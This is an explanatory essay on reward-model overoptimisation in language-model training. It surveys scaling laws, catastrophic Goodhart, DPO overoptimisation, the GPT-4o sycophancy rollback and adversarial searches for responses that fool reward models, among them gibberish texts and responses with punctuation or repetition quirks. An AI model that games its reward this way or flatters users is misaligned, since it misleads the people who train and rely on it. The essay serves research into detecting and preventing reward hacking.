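Measuring the decline with human judges would have taken an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a model instead. Their gold reward was the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while recording the gold reward.

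The gold reward rose and then fell. Measured from the starting policy's average, it followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both differ by method and reward model. This β is not the weight on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

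The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning,

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and R = βd

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score for best-of-n. It is the distance at which the highest score occurs.)

Best-of-n sampling has a known KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so a developer who has estimated α and β can calculate the best n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

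| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The gain peaks at n = 148, but 16 samples give 90% of it with about a ninth of the computation. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping at 70% of the best distance loses only 9% of the gain. Going 30% past the best distance loses just as much and requires far more samples. Because α and β are always uncertain, it makes sense to stop short of the estimated peak.

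The peak is harder to predict for reinforcement learning because its position depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak is at 20 nats. A developer who estimates β as 0.4 when it is really 0.5 will train to 20 nats and end with a gold reward of 1.12, 18% below the peak. Measuring the gold reward throughout the run is safer than extrapolating from its early part.

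### What moved the peak

For both methods, larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons was no better than training for one, but a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons was much better.

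A larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The evidence is weak because only two policy sizes were compared.

A KL limit that works for best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n only picks among the starting policy's responses, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step, and it used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Some of those changes may be unrelated to the reward. The two methods look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

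More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping training earlier would have. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and they tested it with only one policy size and one reward model size.

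Gao and colleagues also estimated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during the run. If a run of total distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. With β = 0.5 and k = 4, a run to the earlier peak would gain another 1.9 points, more than the 1.36 it had reached. That seems too optimistic. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and they didn't test the prediction.

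All these curves are averages, and the gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy ranked a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, its top response was about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the correct answer. The curves describe the gap between the proxy and gold models. They leave out any further gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

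### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

Their theory treats alignment as picking one response from a large pool. Each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy knows nothing about quality. They prove that no policy within the budget can gain more than

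σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part of the proof about K uses a standard inequality. If a new distribution has KL divergence K from an old one, the average of any quantity f under the new distribution is at most K + log E[e^f], where E is the average under the old one. The proof sets f to t times the gain in reward, meaning the reward minus its old average. If the reward is normally distributed under the old distribution with standard deviation σ, then log E[e^f] is t²σ²/2, so the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

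The limit that depends on M comes from counting responses. M comparisons contain at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better than the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of m independent normal variables is at most σ√(2 log m), which gives this limit, up to the extra 1 in the logarithm.

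To show that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, which uses M comparisons. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. Only √(2M) responses are in the ranking, and the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large budgets the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. They prove that the same form holds with noisy labels, though it may take more comparisons to appear.

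The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons. Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 2.3, and a KL budget of 2.6 nats is enough to reach that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the limit is 4.2 and the matching budget is 8.7 nats. Each doubling of the data supports only another 0.7 nats. In best-of-n sampling, doubling n also adds about 0.7 nats, so as a rule of thumb n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Nobody knows p in practice, so a developer can use the theory to scale a budget that already works, but not to choose the first one.

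### What the experiments confirm

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer networks. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They tested each trained proxy with best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

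For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%, so extra data clearly bring diminishing gains. A straight line in log M explained 99.0%, nearly as much as the first curve, because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over these values of M, differing from one by at most about 4% of its range. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, but found no difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted very slightly better.

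The fits also test only how the formula depends on M, because each point already uses the best n, and the free constants a and b absorb σ and p. More fundamentally, the theory assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses they don't mention. All the test responses in the experiment were new, so the entire gain came from generalisation, which the theory represents only by the single number p. I would therefore treat the formula as a good empirical description that the theory suggested.

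In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell after its peak rather than levelling off. The fits in the newer study can't show which happened, because a proxy would contribute the same point whether its gold reward collapsed after the peak or stayed flat. Aouad and colleagues plot full curves for four data sizes, but they don't say in the text which pattern the curves follow.

The theory predicts that the gold reward levels off. Its ideal proxy is the average gold reward given all the comparisons, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Aouad and colleagues warn that a KL budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimisation, but that risk comes from real proxies falling short of the ideal one, which the proof doesn't cover. They also didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning. Their second optimisation method reweights the same 8,192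 responses, so it can't produce the unfamiliar text that a trained policy might.

### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a small KL divergence guarantees that the policy hasn't exploited the reward model. The answer depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Wealth, unlike height, is heavy-tailed.

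Consider a policy that behaves like the starting model except that it produces responses with an error above t with probability 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average proxy reward, since the bonus is t and it arrives 1/t of the time. The cost is roughly

(1/t) · log(1/(tq))

where q is the probability that the starting model would produce such a response. Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, with q = 1/t³. For t = 100, the policy gains about 1.5 points of proxy reward for 0.09 nats. For t = 10,000, it gains the same 1.5 points for 0.002 nats. The cost goes to zero as the exploit gets rarer and more extreme. With an exponential tail, q = e^(−t), the same trick gains 1 point and costs about 1 nat at either cut-off.

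When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, even though their responses are on average no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their proof applies to language models because a response's reward depends only on the finished text.

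The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Using an exploit that the starting model would produce once in a trillion responses adds little KL divergence, but a policy that learns from its own samples will probably never find it. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a weak penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence. They are more worried about setups that cap the KL divergence or hold it near a target, where making the exploit more extreme gains the most reward for a given KL divergence.

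They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random token sequences and of ordinary chatbot text looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A gradient-guided search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best sequence from this search 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy. Best-of-n sampling would need more than a million samples to reach the same divergence.

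This is reassuring for those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The tests also measured the tail of the score, which isn't quite the same as the tail of the error. A developer can also remove the danger by capping the reward, since a bounded score can't have a heavy tail. A cap does harm only if very large rewards are sometimes deserved, as in trading, where a few huge gains or losses matter most.

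Light-tailed errors can still lead to overoptimisation, as with the reward model that has errors on middling responses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that errors in real reward models probably depend on response quality, and that the KL penalty alone can't explain how well reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO, which has a quadratic loss, and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. The gold reward was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in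 the dataset.

As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter model often performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly did. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n, so the data evidently can't distinguish the two.

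The training loss doesn't show the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate well. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore be overoptimised, so developers should compare checkpoints by the quality of their outputs.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to an underspecified loss, which depends only on the ratio between the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities, relative to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.3 each and everything else 0.4. Training could raise the chosen response to 0.57 and lower the rejected one to 0.03. It could also lower them to 0.019 and 0.001 and put the remaining 0.98 on responses that no annotator saw. The ratio is 19 to 1 in both cases, so the loss is the same.

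In a small artificial environment with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the data. An explicit reward model's scores for unseen responses are also unconstrained. But the policy trained against it generates those responses during training, so a developer can inspect them or have people label them, whereas offline DPO generates nothing until someone tests the trained model.

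Penalising length didn't stop the decline. It changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, and at small KL divergences the penalised model did worse than the unpenalised one. Length accounted for more of the implicit reward in smaller models and at smaller KL budgets. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature available.

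### Why a completely safe proxy is rare

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, they are unhackable, and a developer can optimise the proxy without limit and never lower the expected true reward.

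Their simplest example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

The condition is much harder to meet for policies that sample their responses at random, as language models do, and a proxy can fail it even if it ranks every pair of responses correctly. Suppose three responses A, B and C have gold rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0, so the proxy ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always writes B has a gold reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A policy that writes A or C with equal probability averages 1 on both, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

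Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a geometric reason. At any policy, each reward has a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise it fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, a small step along their difference (proxy minus true, with each first scaled to length 1) raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Ruling this out everywhere requires the gradients to point the same way at every policy, and then the two rewards order all policies identically.

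Restricting attention to a finite list of policies helps, unlike restricting it to policies that the proxy rates highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line when described by how often they visit each state and take each action.

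The definition counts any pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would visit. In the example with three responses, best-of-n sampling would correctly pick A whenever it appeared. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to just two policies, the starting policy and the one that is optimal for the proxy. That is close to what a developer needs to know, which is whether the trained model is better than the one it replaced. The theorem does rule out certifying a reward model as safe for every policy. Developers can still test the policies that training produces, or look for a reward model's faults in advance, for instance by checking where the members of an ensemble disagree.

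### The ChatGPT sycophancy rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company explained in a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

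According to the post, the usual offline evaluations looked good, and so did tests of the new model with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the model.

The case shows that changing the reward can make a deployed model worse without standard measurements detecting it. The user tests were a poor safeguard because they measured whether people liked the responses, which was close to what the new signal rewarded. If the gold measure shares the proxy's bias, the two rise together and the developer sees no peak in the gold measure.

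It is much weaker evidence about overoptimisation in the sense of the curves above. OpenAI published neither gold rewards at different KL divergences nor a comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal, so its explanation is an informed judgement about several changes made at once. The reward signal may also have had few prediction errors. A model that predicts thumbs-up ratings perfectly will still reward flattery if users do. In that case, stopping training earlier would have made the fault milder, but correcting it would have required a different reward.

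## Searching for faults before training begins

A faulty reward is easiest to correct before any policy has trained on it. Most developers first check the reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark, which measures how well it ranks ordinary responses. This accuracy is a poor guide to how the model will score the unusual responses a policy may produce late in training, and it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

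### What a benchmark score predicts

The RewardBench 2 benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The paper also tested whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is.

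Benchmark scores predict how well reward models pick responses in best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter policy, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Decent reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all raised it to about the level of a DPO-trained version, which scored 60.3. But some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. These reward models either came from a different model family than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts.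 Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

The contrast makes sense because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, while the size of each PPO update depends on the differences between them.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make responses with above-average rewards more probable. In the simplest case, the gradient for a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the gradient for the good answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.49, it still ranks them correctly, but the gradient is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, fifty times smaller.

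Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Let v be the variance of the scores among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times v^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The bound holds for raising either the gold reward or the proxy. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it scores a single good response far above everything else.

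To test the theory, the researchers trained five reward models for a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The training pairs came from the policy's own responses, from UltraFeedback, or from a mixture of the two. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, with all scores normalised to the same scale.

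| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned proxies worked better than the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. On UltraFeedback, the gain in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy. It correlated most strongly with an average of the two, at 0.94.

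These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them artificial. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so only the artificial, compressed model separates the two. The experiment shows that low variance can slow training, but not how often real reward models are accurate yet have too little variance.

High variance isn't enough either. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it increased its score the most, but with no matching increase in gold reward. The best of the four also depended on the policy, because variance depends on which responses a policy tends to produce.

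The slowdown should matter less with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that divides the rewards in each group of responses by their standard deviation. Evenly compressed scores would give the same updates as the original scores. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only with the public reward models, so they didn't test this.

### Errors that training ignores

Accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally, although some errors hardly affect training. Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt score 1.0 on average, and the reward model gives a good benchmark response 0.2 and a bad one 0.6. The ranking is wrong, but both scores are below average, so training would generally make both responses less likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues call such errors benign in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026).

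Some errors in a proxy reward provably help training. Suppose a policy often writes a mediocre answer with a gold reward of 0.8, rarely writes the best answer, worth 1, and otherwise writes answers worth −1. Training on the gold reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer, where progress can stall for a very long time. If a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, training moves the policy to the best answer without this stall.

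On this basis they propose a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a misranking as an error if every bad response scores below the policy's average. They compared it with ordinary accuracy by training four small policies against 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better, but no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Even a reward model that overrates everything the policy writes would get a perfect harm-aware score, because all the benchmark's bad responses would score below the policy's average.

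Benchmark accuracy can also fail to predict a policy's collapse. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two generative judges, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved while the other collapsed. The judge used in the collapsed run had more often given the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts rested on wrong reasons, compared with 40% for the other judge.

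Lai and colleagues report correlations with policy quality of only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy, and 0.92 to 0.96 for a stricter score that also requires the right reason. The collapsed run accounts for much of that contrast. Without it, their published scores for the other six judges give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Ordinary accuracy thus ranked the working judges fairly well but gave no warning about the one that failed, which is the case a developer most needs to catch. (Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges against them, so the stricter score partly measures agreement with Gemini.)

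Benchmarks closer to the intended use seem to predict policy quality better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies on multilingual prompts. An existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. Ma and colleagues similarly report that their benchmark of personal preferences predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks do. In both cases, the benchmark's makers chose the tasks it had to predict, so a developer shouldn't expect the same advantage on other tasks. Labelling a few hundred pairs of the policy's own outputs gives a more direct test of the reward model.

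### Searching for overrated responses

Even pairs from the starting policy leave out responses it hasn't yet learned to write. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for these with a method called Adv-RM. They train a separate language model, the adversary, to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another doesn't. If R₁ is the score from the target and R₂ the score from the second reward model, the adversary's reward is

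R₁ − λR₂

where λ is usually greater than 1. The adversary gets this reward only if the target scores the response above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it gets a large penalty. Without the R₂ term, the adversary could simply write good responses. With it, the most rewarding responses are those the second model scores very low.

An attack succeeds if the target reward model prefers the adversary's response to an ordinary one but a judge prefers the ordinary one. The table gives success rates for attacks on three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. For comparison, the last column gives the rate for an ordinary policy that the researchers trained against the target for three times the optimal duration.

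| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced each pair, judged 50 pairs per method, so the human figures below 100% have standard errors of about 5 or 6 points. The two language models judged responses to 128 prompts in both orders, and a preference counted only if it held in both.

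Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to responses without punctuation. Testing only for length bias and sycophancy would have missed all three.

The success rates come from a model trained specifically to find faults. The last column is closer to what a developer would see in ordinary training, and even there the overtrained policies mostly wrote good responses with quirks such as too much formatting.

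Attacks on Skywork-Gemma transferred weakly to the other targets, and attacks on the two Nemotron models didn't transfer between them. This is partly because the attacks on Skywork-Gemma and Nemotron-4 used Llama-Nemotron as the second reward model, so the adversary had learned to avoid responses that Llama-Nemotron also scored highly.

### Retraining on the faults

The responses the adversary finds can become training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary, above-average response as the chosen one. They needed no human labels, because nearly all the attacks in their controlled experiment had produced worse responses. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

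They then trained policies against the new 8-billion-parameter reward models. In a controlled test with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, the peak gold reward rose only slightly, but gold reward declined much less with further training. With human preference data, and with language models as judges, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as under a conventional reward model. The three large targets were not retrained this way.

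Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, even though the same change made policy training two to three times as durable. The gain was presumably small because the benchmark contains few responses like the adversary's.

Two rounds of retraining tripled the total computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting because the adversary's responses are so similar. Another method, which uses responses to other prompts as extra rejected examples, needs less computation and also performed competitively, and the two methods can be combined.

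### Meaningless text with high scores

The Adv-RM attacks were still mostly readable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that meaningless text can also outscore good answers. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored highest on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' evaluation. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts averaged a score of 17.5. One set of gibberish averaged 33.6, and 97.6% of its texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second set averaged 43.8, and all of its texts outscored GPT-5's answers. A related reward model built on Qwen had the same weakness.

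Random tokens scored −3.4 on average and never beat GPT-5's answers. A developer who tested only random text would therefore wrongly conclude that the reward model handles gibberish well.

A policy held near its starting point would probably never write such text. Suppose the text has 2,000 tokens and the starting policy gives each one a probability of one in a million, or 13.8 nats per token. The whole text then comes to about 27,600 nats. Its score is at most about 26 points above GPT-5's, so the gain would outweigh the KL penalty only if the penalty's weight were below about 0.001. Malik and colleagues used 0.05. A limit of 10 nats on the average KL divergence would allow such text in at most about one response in 2,760.

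Repetition lowers the text's penalty, because language models readily continue a repeated pattern. If only the first 100 tokens were that improbable and the others added 0.1 nats each, the total would be about 1,570 nats, and the text's reward would outweigh its penalty at any weight below 0.017. That weight is no longer absurdly small, though it's still about a third of Malik and colleagues' value.

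The policy would also have to sample the text before it could learn from it, and it would effectively never sample text with a probability of e^(−1,570). Shang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified policy that trains on exact gradients instead of samples. If two rewards differ only on responses that are improbable enough at the start, training on either gives nearly the same policy. However, the required starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the theorem gives little assurance for long runs.

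A policy could still reach these texts in small steps if each step raised the score. But in one of the two sets, the texts scored below GPT-5's average when cut to 1,792 tokens, and the score jumped only near the full 2,048. A policy moving towards such a text would get little reward before the jump. Zhang and colleagues found their examples without a KL penalty and without restricting the search to natural language, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training would reach them.

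Partial gibberish is a more realistic worry than fully meaningless text. Adv-RM's adversary started as an ordinary chatbot and learned to insert nonsense into long responses, though it was specifically rewarded for responses on which reward models disagreed. Fully meaningless text matters more when the responses don't come from the policy, for example when a developer uses a reward model to select training data from the web.

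### Ensembles as a detector

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Researchers usually measure the models' disagreement by the standard deviation of their scores. The models have learned from similar preference data, so they tend to agree on responses like those in the data. They may give very different scores to other responses, because the data constrain those scores less.

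Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models that differed only in the random order of their training data. On the starting policy's responses, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05, so disagreement was useless for telling good responses from bad ones. On Adv-RM's responses, where the models disagreed much more, the correlation was −0.70. Adv-RM had selected responses that the first model scored fairly high and the second scored low, so the correlation partly reflects that the second model was right about them. Large disagreement is therefore a reason to inspect a response, but small differences in disagreement mean little.

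### Ensembles as a remedy

The policy can also train on a score that combines several reward models. The simplest is the mean. More pessimistic choices are the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary good answer and two flawed ones as follows.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
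| Good answer | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Flawed answer A | 5.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Flawed answer B | 8.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.9 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

Either flawed answer would win on the first model's score alone. On the mean score, A narrowly loses but B still wins, because averaging the three models' scores only divides one model's error by three. Both lose on the minimum score, however much the first model overrates them.

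Pessimism makes scores less accurate on ordinary responses. If three models have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, taking the mean of their scores cuts the standard deviation of the error to 58% of a single model's, but taking the minimum cuts it only to 75%. The minimum also penalises a good but unusual answer that any one model underrates. Subtracting the standard deviation of their scores has a similar drawback, because disagreement is almost unrelated to quality among ordinary responses.

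A developer has to put the scores on a common scale before taking the minimum across reward models. Each model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, so the minimum of the raw scores may come from whichever model has the lowest offset. One way to rescale them is to subtract each model's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, then divide by the typical spread of that model's scores.

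Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with ensembles that use the mean of their models' scores, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the controlled test, Adv-RM did at least as well as these ensembles, and with human preference data its training was the most stable. They didn't test ensembles that use the minimum score. They also cite earlier studies in which ensembles slowed reward hacking without preventing it. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles also help in another way, because several reward models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's responses nearly the same score.

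### Errors that all members share

Every ensemble method depends on the members making different mistakes. If each member's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the mean over K members has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. The members' shared error also causes no disagreement between them, so the ensemble can't detect it. Adv-RM has the same limitation, because its adversary gains little from a response that both reward models overrate.

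Ensemble members trained on the same preference pairs will share whatever biases the annotators had. A common base model is another likely source of shared errors, since reward models inherit both preferences and abilities from pretraining. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen outperformed 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama in mathematics, whichever preference data they used. The members of a Llama ensemble may therefore all accept the same faulty proof. Wang and colleagues note that a flawed reward model can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Adding similar models wouldn't separate the two.

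The Adv-RM results may show such a shared error. Llama 405B's ratings closely matched those of the human judges for attacks on Skywork-Gemma and Nemotron-4, which aren't Llama models. For attacks on Llama-Nemotron, which is a Llama model, it rated only 24% as worse, compared with 83% for the human judges and 71% for DeepSeek-R1. One case can't establish the cause, but it's a reason not to rely on a judge from the same model family as the target.

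This conflicts with Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models worked best with policies from the same family. A developer can train the policy on a reward model from the policy's own family and use reward models from other families only to check the first model's scores.

### A sequence of checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. The first five need only labelled or edited responses and some scoring, while training Adv-RM's adversary took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs. The developer should repeat all the checks after any retraining, because correcting one bias can shift optimisation towards another.

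| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on benchmark categories close to the intended use | Poor ranking of ordinary responses |
| Accuracy on labelled pairs written by the starting policy | Good benchmark results that don't carry over to this policy |
| Variance of scores among responses to the same prompt | Scores too close together to train the policy efficiently |
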